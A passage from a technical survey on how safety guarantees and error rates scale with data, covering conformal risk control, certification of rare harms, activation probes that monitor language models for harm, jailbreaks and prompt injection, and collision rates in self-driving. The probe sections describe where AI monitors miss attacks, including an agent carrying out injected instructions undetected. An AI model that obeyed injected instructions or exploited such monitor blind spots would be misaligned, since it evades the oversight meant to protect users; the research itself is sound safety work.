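where s is the standard deviation of g in those cases and t comes from Student's t-distribution. During selection, the algorithm doubles this margin to avoid candidates that would only just pass. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". More data therefore makes it more likely to return a solution at all, and also lets it consider less cautious candidates.

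Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed doses that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials. It needed one to five months of data to improve on the initial treatment, and the patient would have stayed on that treatment until then.

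The t-test is an approximation and is unsuitable for rare yes-or-no harms. If 20 cases contain no failures, the sample standard deviation s is zero and the margin disappears, so the candidate passes a 1% limit on the failure rate. The exact binomial upper bound on the failure rate for the same 20 cases is 14%. A Seldonian algorithm can avoid this problem by using an exact bound.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same method to language models. The method trains a candidate model on part of the data, uses the rest to calculate an upper bound on unsafe behaviour, and returns the model only if the bound is low enough. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but cannot regulate a model that someone else has trained.

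### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control adjusts a finished model, whoever trained it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, assume that the model has a setting λ for its caution and that raising λ never increases the loss on any case. The loss can be any bounded measure of harm, with a maximum of B. The developer measures the average loss R(λ) on n calibration cases at each setting, adds an imaginary case with the worst possible loss, and picks the least cautious setting that satisfies

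(n · R(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The method works because the next real case is interchangeable with the n calibration cases. Any of these n + 1 cases was equally likely to come last, so the expected loss on the new case equals the average loss over all of them. The imaginary worst case keeps this average within the limit.

For yes-or-no failures and a 1% limit, the rule allows 2 failures in 300 cases, 9 in 1,000 and 99 in 10,000. It is more lenient than the exact binomial test because it only guarantees a violation rate of at most 1% on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 1,000 cases, there is a 46% chance that the chosen threshold has a violation rate above 1%. In an experiment on finding tumours in images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the share of tumour pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share averaged 9.87%,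 with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded the limit.

In exchange, the sacrifice in performance shrinks faster as n grows. Under mild conditions, the expected loss is at most 2B/(n + 1) below the limit, so the average margin shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. The exponent of this data law is therefore about 1 for a limit that holds on average and 0.5 for one that holds with high confidence. Someone deploying a single system will usually want the high-confidence limit.

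The guarantee requires that more caution never increases the loss. Without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to losses that break the condition, if the algorithm that chooses the setting is sufficiently stable.

### The scenario approach

Engineers have a related method that needs no separate test set. In the scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi set out in 2006, a designer chooses d adjustable numbers, such as the settings of a robot's controller. They draw N random scenarios and find the cheapest design that meets the safety constraint in all of them. For convex problems, in which any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable, *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) gives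 the sample size as

N = (2d + 2 ln(1/δ)) / ε

With this many scenarios, the design's violation rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a 1% limit and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 800 scenarios for one adjustable number and 2,600 for ten. It includes the term 2d because the same data are used to choose the design and to certify it. Kim and colleagues' pessimistic margin has a similar purpose. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but even if it were, a network with a billion parameters would need about 200 billion scenarios.

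The scenario approach remains useful for controllers with few settings, and *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) applies it to control based on recorded data. But adding scenarios only adds constraints, which improves safety and lowers performance. To gain performance at a fixed violation rate, the designer has to discard some constraints and use a bound that accounts for their removal.

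### Where the gain ends

For a fixed model, calibration data can stop adding much after a few hundred cases. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) certified answers on MASSIVE, a data set of voice-assistant commands, with a 10% error limit and 90% confidence. The share of cases it could certify rose from 62% with 150 calibration cases to 94% with 549, so more calibration data could add at most 6 percentage points.

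*Pause and Reflect* (2026) applied conformal risk control to a language model solving school mathematics problems. Raising the number of calibration cases from 50 to 500 increased the average yield of accepted answers only from 77% to 80%. The yield's standard deviation across random splits fell from 8.3 to 2.0 percentage points, so the additional cases mainly made the result more predictable.

A model's weakness can limit how many of its outputs can be approved at a required accuracy. Priye and colleagues certified the tool calls of Qwen2.5-14B, a language model that chose the right call 83% of the time. Their system could approve 79% of the calls if 80% of approved calls had to be correct, but only 17% if 90% had to be correct. For a more accurate content-moderation model, 97% of decisions could be approved at the 90% requirement.

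Training can raise the performance achievable with a fixed set of calibration cases. Messoudi and Mansar fine-tuned a small model, Kev-0.8B, on about 10,000 labelled examples. On WildGuardMix, with the same 849 calibration cases and a 15% limit, the share of harmless requests it kept rose from 41.9% to 82.5%.

Developers with few labels must therefore decide how to divide them between training and calibration. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) studied this choice for models that answer questions about medical images, allowing at most 20% of accepted answers to be wrong. In a combined test of five models with 1,000 labels, using half of the labels to train a confidence estimator raised the certified share of answers from 6.8% to 37.6%. But for one strong model with 500 labels, using all of them to set the threshold certified 48.7% of answers, while splitting them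 certified only 5.1%. With a 5% limit on wrong answers, no combination of model, method and number of labels certified any answers.

### What the guarantees assume

The exact binomial test makes no assumptions about how the model works, but it does make several about the data.

The guarantee requires independent cases. In the medical study, all five models answered each question and tended to get the same ones wrong. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated the answers as independent, one confidence estimator appeared to certify 26.9% of them. When they counted each question as one case, it certified 6.0%. The threshold that certified 26.9% had an average error of 20.9% on new questions, above the limit. For the same reason, 10,000 harmful requests written by rewording 100 originals may provide little more evidence than 100 cases.

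The test cases must also come from the same distribution as the cases in use. Suppose 10% of the harmful requests in a test disguise their purpose, and 5% of these get through, compared with 0.3% of the others. The overall violation rate is 0.77%, and the system would probably pass a test with 10,000 cases. If attackers notice and disguise half of all harmful requests, the rate rises to about 2.7%. Collecting more test cases from the original distribution does not help with this, though some bounds allow for particular kinds of distribution shift.

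The labels must also be correct. If a grader overlooks one harmful answer in five, a certified limit of 1% is actually a limit of 1.25%. If the grader instead marks 1% of acceptable answers as harmful, even a perfect filter will almost always fail the test.

Finally, the developer must not use the same test repeatedly to look for a system that passes. If 20 filters all have a true failure rate at the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming their results are independent. The standard correction divides δ by the number of attempts. For 20 attempts, this raises the number of failure-free cases needed for a 1% limit from 299 to 597. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) points out that the correction can be far too strict for neighbouring thresholds on a single filter, since they admit nearly the same cases. In *Certified by Abstention*,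 dropping the correction raised the average share of accepted cases from 21% to 43%, but the guarantee no longer had a proof.

### The cost of certifying rare harms

A perfect record on n cases bounds the violation rate at 3/n, so a limit of one in a million requires about three million cases without a failure. The numbers are larger for driving. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

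A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars' death rate were the same as human drivers', estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. The calculation also assumes that the cars do not change, but a developer would probably update the software many times during even the shortest of these tests.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything else that engineers know about a car. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, one of the researchers who later redid the analysis argues that this is unrealistic, because nobody would put a car on the road without prior reasons to trust it. The later analysis combines those reasons with the miles driven. Strong safety claims are still hard to prove, and the confidence that test driving can provide depends heavily on how much confidence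 was justified beforehand.

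## Safety probes: how detection error falls with labels and model size

Held-out tests only measure a filter. To improve it, a developer has to train it on more labels or change its design. One of the designs that needs the least computation is a safety probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, and scores how likely the text is to be harmful or false. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. However, every new model needs its own probe, and developers usually find out how good it is only after paying for the labels.

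Wu and Wei asked whether the size of the model and the number of labels are enough to predict a probe's error in advance.

### How Wu and Wei measured probe error

Detection error here is 1 − AUROC. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an error of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 0.

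Public safety data sets turned out to be too easy for this purpose. On 14 of them, a simple classifier that saw only which words and word pairs occurred, without any language model, reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. On half of them, a probe reached 0.90 after just 32 labels, which leaves little room for a learning curve. Wu and Wei therefore built six data sets from minimal pairs, which are pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label:

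- **Truth:** a factual statement, and the same statement with a wrong answer swapped in.
- **Sycophancy:** a user makes a true or a false claim and the assistant agrees with it.
- **Policy violation:** the same content next to a rule it breaks or a rule it doesn't break.
- **General harm:** a harmful request and a harmless twin, such as printing passable banknotes and printing stage money.
- **Jailbreak:** the same requests inside text that pushes a model to ignore its rules.
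- **Prompt injection:** the same requests hidden in data that an agent reads, such as an e-mail or a web page.

Wu and Wei trained probes on between 32 and a million labels from each data set and scored them on 36,000 other examples. They used 20 base models, which have not had the training that turns a model into a chatbot, from five families and with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

They compared a last-token probe, which reads a single layer of the model at the last token, with an all-layer probe, which reads every layer at every token and uses the highest smoothed score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues introduced the all-layer probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

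### The floor law

The main example is the all-layer probe on the truth task, with the seven models of the Qwen2.5 family. With a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest. Wu and Wei describe this fall with a power law:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. Doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 0.86, and halving the error requires a model about 23 times larger.

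They treat E(N), the error at a million labels, as the floor, though some curves were still falling at that point. On prompt injection, for example, the 32-billion-parameter model needed about 530,000 labels to reach an error of 0.05.

This floor depends on the model, unlike the constant c in the first section's formula. A developer who has run out of useful labels can still lower the floor by monitoring a larger model.

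### The label law

The second law describes how the error approaches the floor as the number of labels, D, increases:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D·√N)

With no labels, the last fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. As labels accumulate, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the error approaches E(N). For this probe, task and model family, B is 3,400. The error is halfway between 0.5 and E(N) when D equals B/√N, so a model four times larger needs half as many labels to reach its own halfway point.

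Take the model with 7.6 billion parameters and 10,000 labels. Its floor is 0.15 × 7.6^(−0.22), or 0.096. D·√N is about 27,600, so the fraction is 3,400/31,000, or 0.11. The predicted error is then 0.096 + 0.404 × 0.11, which is 0.14. Other numbers of labels give:

| Labels | Error above the floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.223 | 0.319 |
| 10,000 | 0.044 | 0.140 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.101 |
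| 1 million | 0.0005 | 0.096 |

This is a saturating curve, not a pure power law. While D·√N is far below B, the error stays near 0.5. Once D·√N is far above B, the error above the floor shrinks in proportion to 1/D, which is an exponent of 1 in the first section's formula. Hestness and colleagues mostly found much smaller exponents, from 0.07 to 0.35. But the error is soon almost at the floor, so more labels barely lower it. For this model, the second 50,000 labels would lower the error by about 0.005.

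The last-token probe learns more gradually. Wu and Wei had to add a constant for the steepness of its curve, and the best value on Qwen2.5 was 0.61 instead of 1. On the truth task, it did better than the all-layer probe when labels were scarce, but the all-layer probe overtook it at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. Since a frontier consists of the best attainable results, a law for it would have to switch from the last-token probe's curve to the all-layer probe's where the two cross.

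### How well the laws fit

Across the 70 measurements of Qwen2.5 on the truth task, the label law deviates from the measured error by 0.030 (root mean square) and by at most 0.115. The worked example is one of the weaker fits. The 7.6-billion-parameter model needed about 6,200 labels to reach an error of 0.20 and 16,000 to reach 0.15, so its error at 10,000 labels was between 0.15 and 0.20, above the predicted 0.14. Its error never quite fell to 0.10, although the predicted floor is 0.096.

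A larger model can need more labels to reach the same error. To reach an error of 0.20, the 14-billion-parameter model needed 2,100 labels and the 32-billion-parameter model needed 4,700.

The largest deviation on any task, 0.122, is on general harm, probably because of the assumed steepness. When Wu and Wei let the steepness vary, the best value for general harm was 0.42, which cut the typical deviation from 0.040 to 0.012. For prompt injection it was 0.37, which cut the typical deviation from 0.045 to 0.015. When the label count is already large, multiplying it by ten leaves 10% of the removable error at a steepness of 1, but about 40% at these values. A developer who relied on the standard formula would therefore greatly overestimate how much the next batch of labels would reduce error.

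The floor law fits the policy violation task worst, with a typical deviation of 0.016 compared with 0.005 to 0.010 on the other five tasks. The task's labels mix human votes, categories from the original data sets and language models' judgements, and Wu and Wei suspect they are noisier. The task is also among those that need the most labels. Even the largest model needed 88,000 labels to reach an error of 0.10, compared with 2,900 on the truth task, and no model reached 0.05.

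### Predictions for larger models and more labels

Wu and Wei also tested the laws by fitting them to the smallest models in a family and predicting the error of the next size up. With the largest number of labels, the prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%.

Models of neighbouring sizes have similar errors, so a forecast can be close without a good law. A useful baseline is to assume that the next model will have the same error as the last one. This forecast was within 25% of the measured error in 49% of cases, compared with 72% for the floor law.

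The finding that 72% of predictions were within 0.02 applies only to the end of the learning curve, where the label law is not used. When Wu and Wei predicted the next model's whole learning curve, 47% of 702 predictions were within 0.02.

The most direct test of a data-scaling law is to fit it without the largest datasets and then predict the error at those sizes. Wu and Wei fitted the Qwen2.5 curves on up to 100,000 labels and predicted the error at a million. For the all-layer probe, 52% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error, and the median miss was 0.019. In the worked example, the law predicts that this tenfold increase in labels will lower the error by less than 0.005, so the median miss is about four times the improvement a developer would want to forecast. For the last-token probe, 76% of the predictions were within 0.02, and the median miss was 0.008.

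The laws were more useful for choosing between more labels and a larger model. Wu and Wei measured compute as parameters times labels and considered 45 cases in which both options reached the target error and one used at least twice as much compute as the other. The laws correctly predicted which option would use less compute in 73% of these cases. The formulas of Hoffmann and colleagues and of Kaplan and colleagues were right in 38% and 44%, both worse than chance. The simple rule of moving to the larger model once the current curve has flattened was right in 58%. This measure covers only computing, so a team that pays experts for each label might face a different choice.

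The laws also helped in choosing a probe. For the 32-billion-parameter model on the truth task, they predicted that the all-layer probe would overtake the last-token probe at 9,300 labels, and the measured curves crossed at 9,100. Across 200 random combinations of model and number of labels, choosing by the laws gave the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, 82% of the time. Switching probes at a fixed 10,000 labels did so 68% of the time.

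### Limits of the study

Wu and Wei fitted the laws to base models, but a deployed monitor is used on a model that has had further training. They tested the laws on the chatbot versions of Qwen2.5, using the last-token probe. The laws overestimated the error in all 56 measurements, by 0.084 on average. Further training seems to make false statements easier to detect in these models, but a developer has to fit the constants again.

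Fitting the constants takes several models. Qwen2.5 has seven sizes, but the other four families have only two to four. When Wu and Wei fitted the floor law to just two neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, their estimates of α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. The estimate became stable only with about four sizes spanning a factor of ten. The constants also differ between families and tasks. On the truth task, B ranges from about 400 for Qwen3.5 to 3,400 for Qwen2.5.

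The results are averages over three training runs, so they may understate what a developer can achieve by training many probes and keeping the best one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that results vary a lot with a probe's random starting values, particularly for non-linear probes. Google DeepMind has used this work in probes that detect attempts to misuse Gemini for cyberattacks.

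### What AUROC leaves out

A probe's scores define a frontier like that of the filter in the first section, with one operating point for each threshold.

The error 1 − AUROC is the share of harmless requests that the filter refuses, averaged over all violation rates from 0% to 100%. Violation rates below 1% get a hundredth of the weight in this average, while those above 50%, where the filter misses most harmful requests, get half. Wu and Wei's laws therefore predict the frontier's average height but not its shape.

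Harmless inputs far outnumber harmful ones, so a deployed monitor uses only the small part of the curve where the false-alarm rate is very low. What matters is how many harmful inputs it catches there. Suppose a chatbot gets a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter with a 5% false-alarm rate would refuse about 50,000 harmless requests a day, and one with a 0.1% rate about 1,000. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) makes the same argument about monitors that screen everything an agent reads for attacks.

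To get from AUROC to a detection rate, we need to know how the scores are distributed. The simplest assumption is that harmful and harmless examples both have normally distributed scores with the same variance. At a false-alarm rate f, the detection rate is then

Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − f))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. This gives:

| Probe error | AUROC | Detected at 5% false alarms | Detected at 1% | Detected at 0.1% |
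|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.86 | 45% | 21% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

A steep fall in probe error can leave a monitor that allows few false alarms almost as weak as before. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, cutting probe error tenfold, from 0.10 to 0.01, reduces the share of harmful requests missed only from 90% to 42%. In the worked example, increasing the labels from 10,000 to an unlimited number would raise detection from 6% to 11%.

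### Results at fixed false-alarm rates

Real scores do not follow the normal model closely, so detection can be better or worse than the model predicts. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, set thresholds on held-out harmless cases with a guarantee much like the exact binomial test in the previous section. On a data set of high-stakes requests, a monitor that combined activations with the wording of the request had an AUROC of 0.957. With the threshold set to limit false alarms to 5%, the monitor had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% in the test and detected 64% of the high-stakes requests. For the same AUROC and a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, the normal model predicts about 48% detection.

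The opposite happened when Gao tried to predict whether an agent would carry out an injected instruction. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but at the threshold set to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. If the cases are independent, the probe's true detection rate at that threshold is probably below 8%. The main probe in the same experiment raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases at a threshold meant to keep them below 10%, which points to a distribution shift between calibration and test.

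AUROC and detection can move in opposite directions. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a probe to predict whether a model would refuse a request, using an objective that counted only performance at low false-alarm rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the threshold for a 10% false-alarm limit rose from 78% to 81%, and there were fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at a 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

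Very low false-alarm limits also need a lot of calibration data. The 3/n rule from the previous section applies here too, so a 0.1% limit takes about 3,000 independent harmless cases. Agents make this harder because a monitor may score each task many times. Gao calculates that with ten independent checks, a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes 40% per task.

Wu and Wei come closest to a law for the frontier in an appendix, where they refitted their formulas to the share of harmful examples missed at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%. This share is the violation rate at a performance of 99% and 99.9%, respectively. For the all-layer probe on four tasks, the typical deviation was between 0.022 and 0.058 at the 1% rate and between 0.011 and 0.033 at the 0.1% rate. These fits are about as good as those for AUROC, so the same kind of curve can describe an operating point that matters in practice.

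This evidence is weaker than it looks. The appendix gives neither the fitted constants nor an extrapolation test at these false-alarm rates, so a developer cannot use the fit to forecast a violation rate. The fit at the 0.1% false-alarm rate may also be close partly because some probes miss nearly everything, and a curve that starts at a 99.9% miss rate is easy to fit. Only 18 of the 18,000 harmless test examples lie above the threshold at 0.1%, so a few unusual examples can shift the result.

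### Probes in use

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) instead fixed the detection rate and measured false alarms, using probes that look for mistakes in how language models call software tools. When set to catch 90% of the mistakes, probes on models with 70 billion parameters raised false alarms on about 34% of correct calls on average, compared with 50% to 60% for models with about 8 billion. A larger model therefore improved performance at a fixed violation rate, although even 34% would be far too high for most uses.

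Probes can do much better when harmful cases differ clearly from harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues built a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set its threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, the attack success rate was about 1.4%. A conversation about nerve gas is easier to distinguish from ordinary chat than from a nearly identical harmless conversation, so the errors on Wu and Wei's minimal pairs can't be used to estimate the violation rate on ordinary traffic.

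False alarms also affect some harmless users more than others. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate language model trained for the same job. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the system without probes, reports false alarms on 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and on 26% of those from the much harder GPQA. With resistance to attacks held fixed, larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on both sets, so increasing model size improved the trade-off here too.

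Cunningham and colleagues trained the Claude probe on about a quarter of their examples and found that using more did not improve it. The label law predicts this for a large model whose detection error is near its floor. Some design changes improved the probe, including reading all layers instead of a few and averaging the score over neighbouring tokens.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) further improved this kind of probe by training it to look for several suspicious passages instead of one, because single technical terms had been setting off false alarms in harmless biology conversations. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.974, and the change removed 31% of the remaining error. The detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate rose by 36% relative to the baseline, about three times the gain the normal model would predict.

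Developers can also avoid running a probe at a very strict threshold by having a larger classifier check the exchanges it flags. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%. Under the normal model, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 detects 77% of harmful cases if it flags 5.5% of harmless ones, but only 17% if it flags 0.05%. The larger classifier must then separate the harmful exchanges from the false alarms, so the violation rate of the whole system depends on both the probe and the classifier.

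## Driving: how collision rates change with more driving data

A self-driving car that drifts half a metre towards the kerb has to continue from there, whereas a probe's mistake on one text has no effect on the next text in the test. Researchers therefore measure driving in two ways, which often lead to different conclusions about the value of more data.

### Open-loop error and closed-loop results

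In an open-loop test, the system gets a recording of human driving and predicts the car's path over the next few seconds. The usual score is displacement error, the distance in metres between the predicted path and the one the human drove. The car never follows the prediction, so small errors cannot build up.

In a closed-loop test, the system drives in a simulator, and each action changes what it encounters next. Only this kind of test lets researchers measure both safety, by counting collisions, and performance, by measuring progress towards the destination. A car that never moves, for example, has few collisions but makes no progress. Displacement error, the distance between the system's path and the human driver's, cannot separate safety from performance. A path half a metre to the left of the human's gets the same score whether that space is empty or contains a cyclist.

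A driving system can improve substantially with little change in its displacement error. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) compressed the visual information that reaches the planner, the part of the system that chooses a path. The planner's success rate on 220 simulated routes rose from 36% to 57%, while its open-loop displacement error fell only from 1.45 to 1.43 metres.

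### Waymo's scaling study

The largest study comes from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used about 500,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers (447,000 in their detailed count). They trained 84 models, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, to predict the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once. The loss fell as a power law in training compute, and the fit improved considerably when the formula included a minimum loss.

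This law is for compute, which is used for both a larger model and more training examples. With ten times the compute, the best model has about 4.3 times as many parameters and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving model is also about 50 times smaller than the best language model for the same compute, so driving needs far more data relative to model size. In one experiment on data alone, ten miles of observing other road users reduced the loss as much as two or three miles of recordings of the car's own driver.

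For the closed-loop test, the researchers briefly trained each model to follow a route and ran it in 30-second simulations. A model could have avoided collisions just by driving slowly and falling behind, so they adjusted how strongly each model favored progress. They did this until all the models had about the same ratio of scenarios where the model got much farther than the human driver to scenarios where it got much less far. Most studies of driving data omit this step, which puts the models at comparable operating points.

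The number of failed scenarios fell with compute, in step with the loss. A scenario counted as failed if the car collided or travelled much further or much less far than the human driver. The published total does not separate these outcomes, so the collision rate could have fallen faster or slower than the total. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their range of compute is too narrow to establish a power law for closed-loop results. Waymo is less careful in its blog post about the study, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, where it writes that developers can begin to know "with certainty" that better and larger data and models will improve performance.

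### Collisions and progress measured together

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports separate figures for collisions, departures from the road and goal progress, which is the share of the distance to the goal that the car covered. The researchers used nine-second scenes from Waymo's public data set, leaving out those with traffic lights or overpasses. One model learned by imitating the recorded drivers' actions, and the other by reinforcement learning in a simulator, driving through the same kind of scene. The researchers trained each model three times on each amount of data, with different random seeds, and tested it on new scenes.

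| Method | Scenes | Collisions | Left the road | Goal progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 100 | 18.3% | 35.2% | 56% |
| Imitation | 1,000 | 10.7% | 11.4% | 75% |
| Imitation | 20,000 | 6.0% | 7.7% | 86% |
| Imitation | 80,000 | 7.3% | 6.5% | 81% |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 | 9.1% | 8.8% | 52% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000 | 6.0% | 7.7% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 | 2.3% | 3.4% | 99% |

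Between 100 and 20,000 scenes, the imitation model's collision rate fell with an exponent of about 0.21, but four times more data brought no further improvement. With reinforcement learning, collisions fell with an exponent of about 0.30 over a hundredfold increase in scenes. The decline got steeper, from an exponent of 0.18 over the first tenfold increase to 0.42 over the second, so there is no sign of it levelling off yet.

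Reinforcement learning with 1,000 scenes did as well as imitation learning with 20,000. From 1,000 to 10,000 scenes, it improved on all three measures, which suggests that the safety-performance frontier moved. However, each model has only one operating point, so the rest of its frontier is unknown.

Imitation's training objective is a more likely reason for its levelling off than a shortage of data or a small model. It rewards a model for copying the driver and never penalises a collision as such. More data would probably not have helped much, because it mainly narrows the gap between collision rates on training scenes and new ones. With 100 scenes, those rates were 12.5% and 18.3%, but with 80,000 they were about the same, at 7.6% and 7.3%. A larger model might do better, since the imitation model had only 1.4 million parameters at every scale, but the reinforcement learning model was slightly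 smaller and had far fewer collisions.

Jeon and colleagues increased simulated training from 0.1 billion to 1 billion steps as they added scenes, so the exponent of 0.30 does not measure the effect of scenes alone. They tested the model in the same simulator it was trained in and did not run an extrapolation test.

Neither method taught the models to spot danger early. Probes trained to predict nearby vehicles' movements from each model's activations showed that more data helped the models ignore distant vehicles. But the vehicle they were about to hit stood out clearly only in the last second before the collision.

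### Where open-loop and closed-loop trends part

In end-to-end driving, one network turns camera images or other sensor data into a path. Two studies of this approach found that open-loop error kept falling after closed-loop safety had stopped improving.

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving data from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Displacement error at the end of a three-second path followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.40 and a high error floor. Their fit implies that unlimited data would lower the error at 8,192 hours by only about 7%. A network with a larger image encoder reached the same error with only about 3,000 hours, so much of that floor comes from the smaller network.

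They also tested extrapolation by fitting the formula on up to 2,048 hours of data and predicting how much the network would need to reach the errors measured at 4,096 and 8,192 hours. The predictions were 2,593 and 4,793 hours, about 40% too low. For turns, the formula predicted 2,789 hours instead of 8,192.

In closed-loop simulator tests, the average distance the car drove before leaving the road levelled off at about one kilometre once training data reached 256 hours. The tests covered only two highway scenarios with little traffic, and the simulator's images differ from the real ones used in training. Adjusting the training images and enlarging the planner did not remove the plateau.

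In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models on between 10,000 and 4 million driving demonstrations. Open-loop error followed a power law with an exponent of 0.188, so ten times the data reduced it by about 35%. Closed-loop scores on 100 driving cases did not follow a power law. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first but slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations, while efficiency and navigation kept rising. Safety makes up only 25% of the study's total score, so the total could keep rising after safety had stopped improving.

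Naumann and colleagues partly blame situations missing from imitation data. Good drivers rarely come close to leaving the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A model that makes a small steering error can end up in a position it has never seen, where it makes a larger one.

Baniodeh and colleagues give a different explanation for why their closed-loop results tracked the loss when many earlier ones had not. Earlier comparisons often involved models with different designs, while they changed only the scale of one design. This doesn't explain Naumann's and Zheng's results, because both kept the design fixed while adding data. But Baniodeh's models also grew with the data, and they predict many possible paths, whereas Naumann's network predicts one.

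Holtz and colleagues tested whether that last difference matters. If half the drivers in the recordings pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a planner trained to output a single path may output the average of the two and hit the obstacle. A diffusion planner, which generates a path from random noise, can produce a path on one side or the other. They trained both kinds on five data sets, each about twice the size of the last. The single-path planner's success rate grew more slowly after about 8,000 scenes, while the diffusion planner's kept rising at the same rate up to the largest data set. At least part of the closed-loop plateau therefore comes from the kind of planner rather than the data.

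### Learning more from each frame

In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained two large models to predict camera images as well as the path the driver took, and compared them with versions that learned only from paths. The path alone gives a model only a few numbers to learn from in each frame. The training sets had 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million frames.

With the largest dataset, image prediction cut collisions by 20% in one model and 16% in the other. Over the full thousandfold range of data, it raised the collision exponent from 0.10 to 0.13 in the first model and from 0.14 to 0.15 in the second. The increases were proportionally larger over the last hundredfold, from 0.03 to 0.06 and from 0.05 to 0.12. But each exponent is based on only two measurements, and the test had only 100 scenarios. The second model's later improvement is also exaggerated, because image prediction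 had made its collisions 11% more common at 700,000 frames.

Li and colleagues did not measure progress in this test, so more cautious driving could account for some of the reduction in collisions. Displacement error was again a poor substitute for counting collisions. Two versions of TransFuser, an older design, were trained on 70 million frames. The larger version stayed closer to the human's path but had 14% more collisions.

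### Mobileye's argument about rare events

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, argue that more data alone will not make end-to-end driving safe enough. They write for Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and their article ends by directing readers to the company's own approach to the problem. Mobileye therefore benefits if people doubt that its competitors can succeed through scale alone.

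They assume that error falls with an exponent of 0.1. Reducing it from 1% to 0.01% then takes 100^(1/0.1), or 10^20, times as much data. The arithmetic is right for a power law without a floor, but the result depends enormously on the exponent:

| Exponent | Source | Data to halve the error | Data to cut it a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's assumption | 1,024 times | 10^20 times |
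| 0.15 | Li and colleagues, collisions, best model | about 100 times | about 2 × 10^13 times |
| 0.188 | Zheng and colleagues, displacement error | about 40 times | about 4 × 10^10 times |
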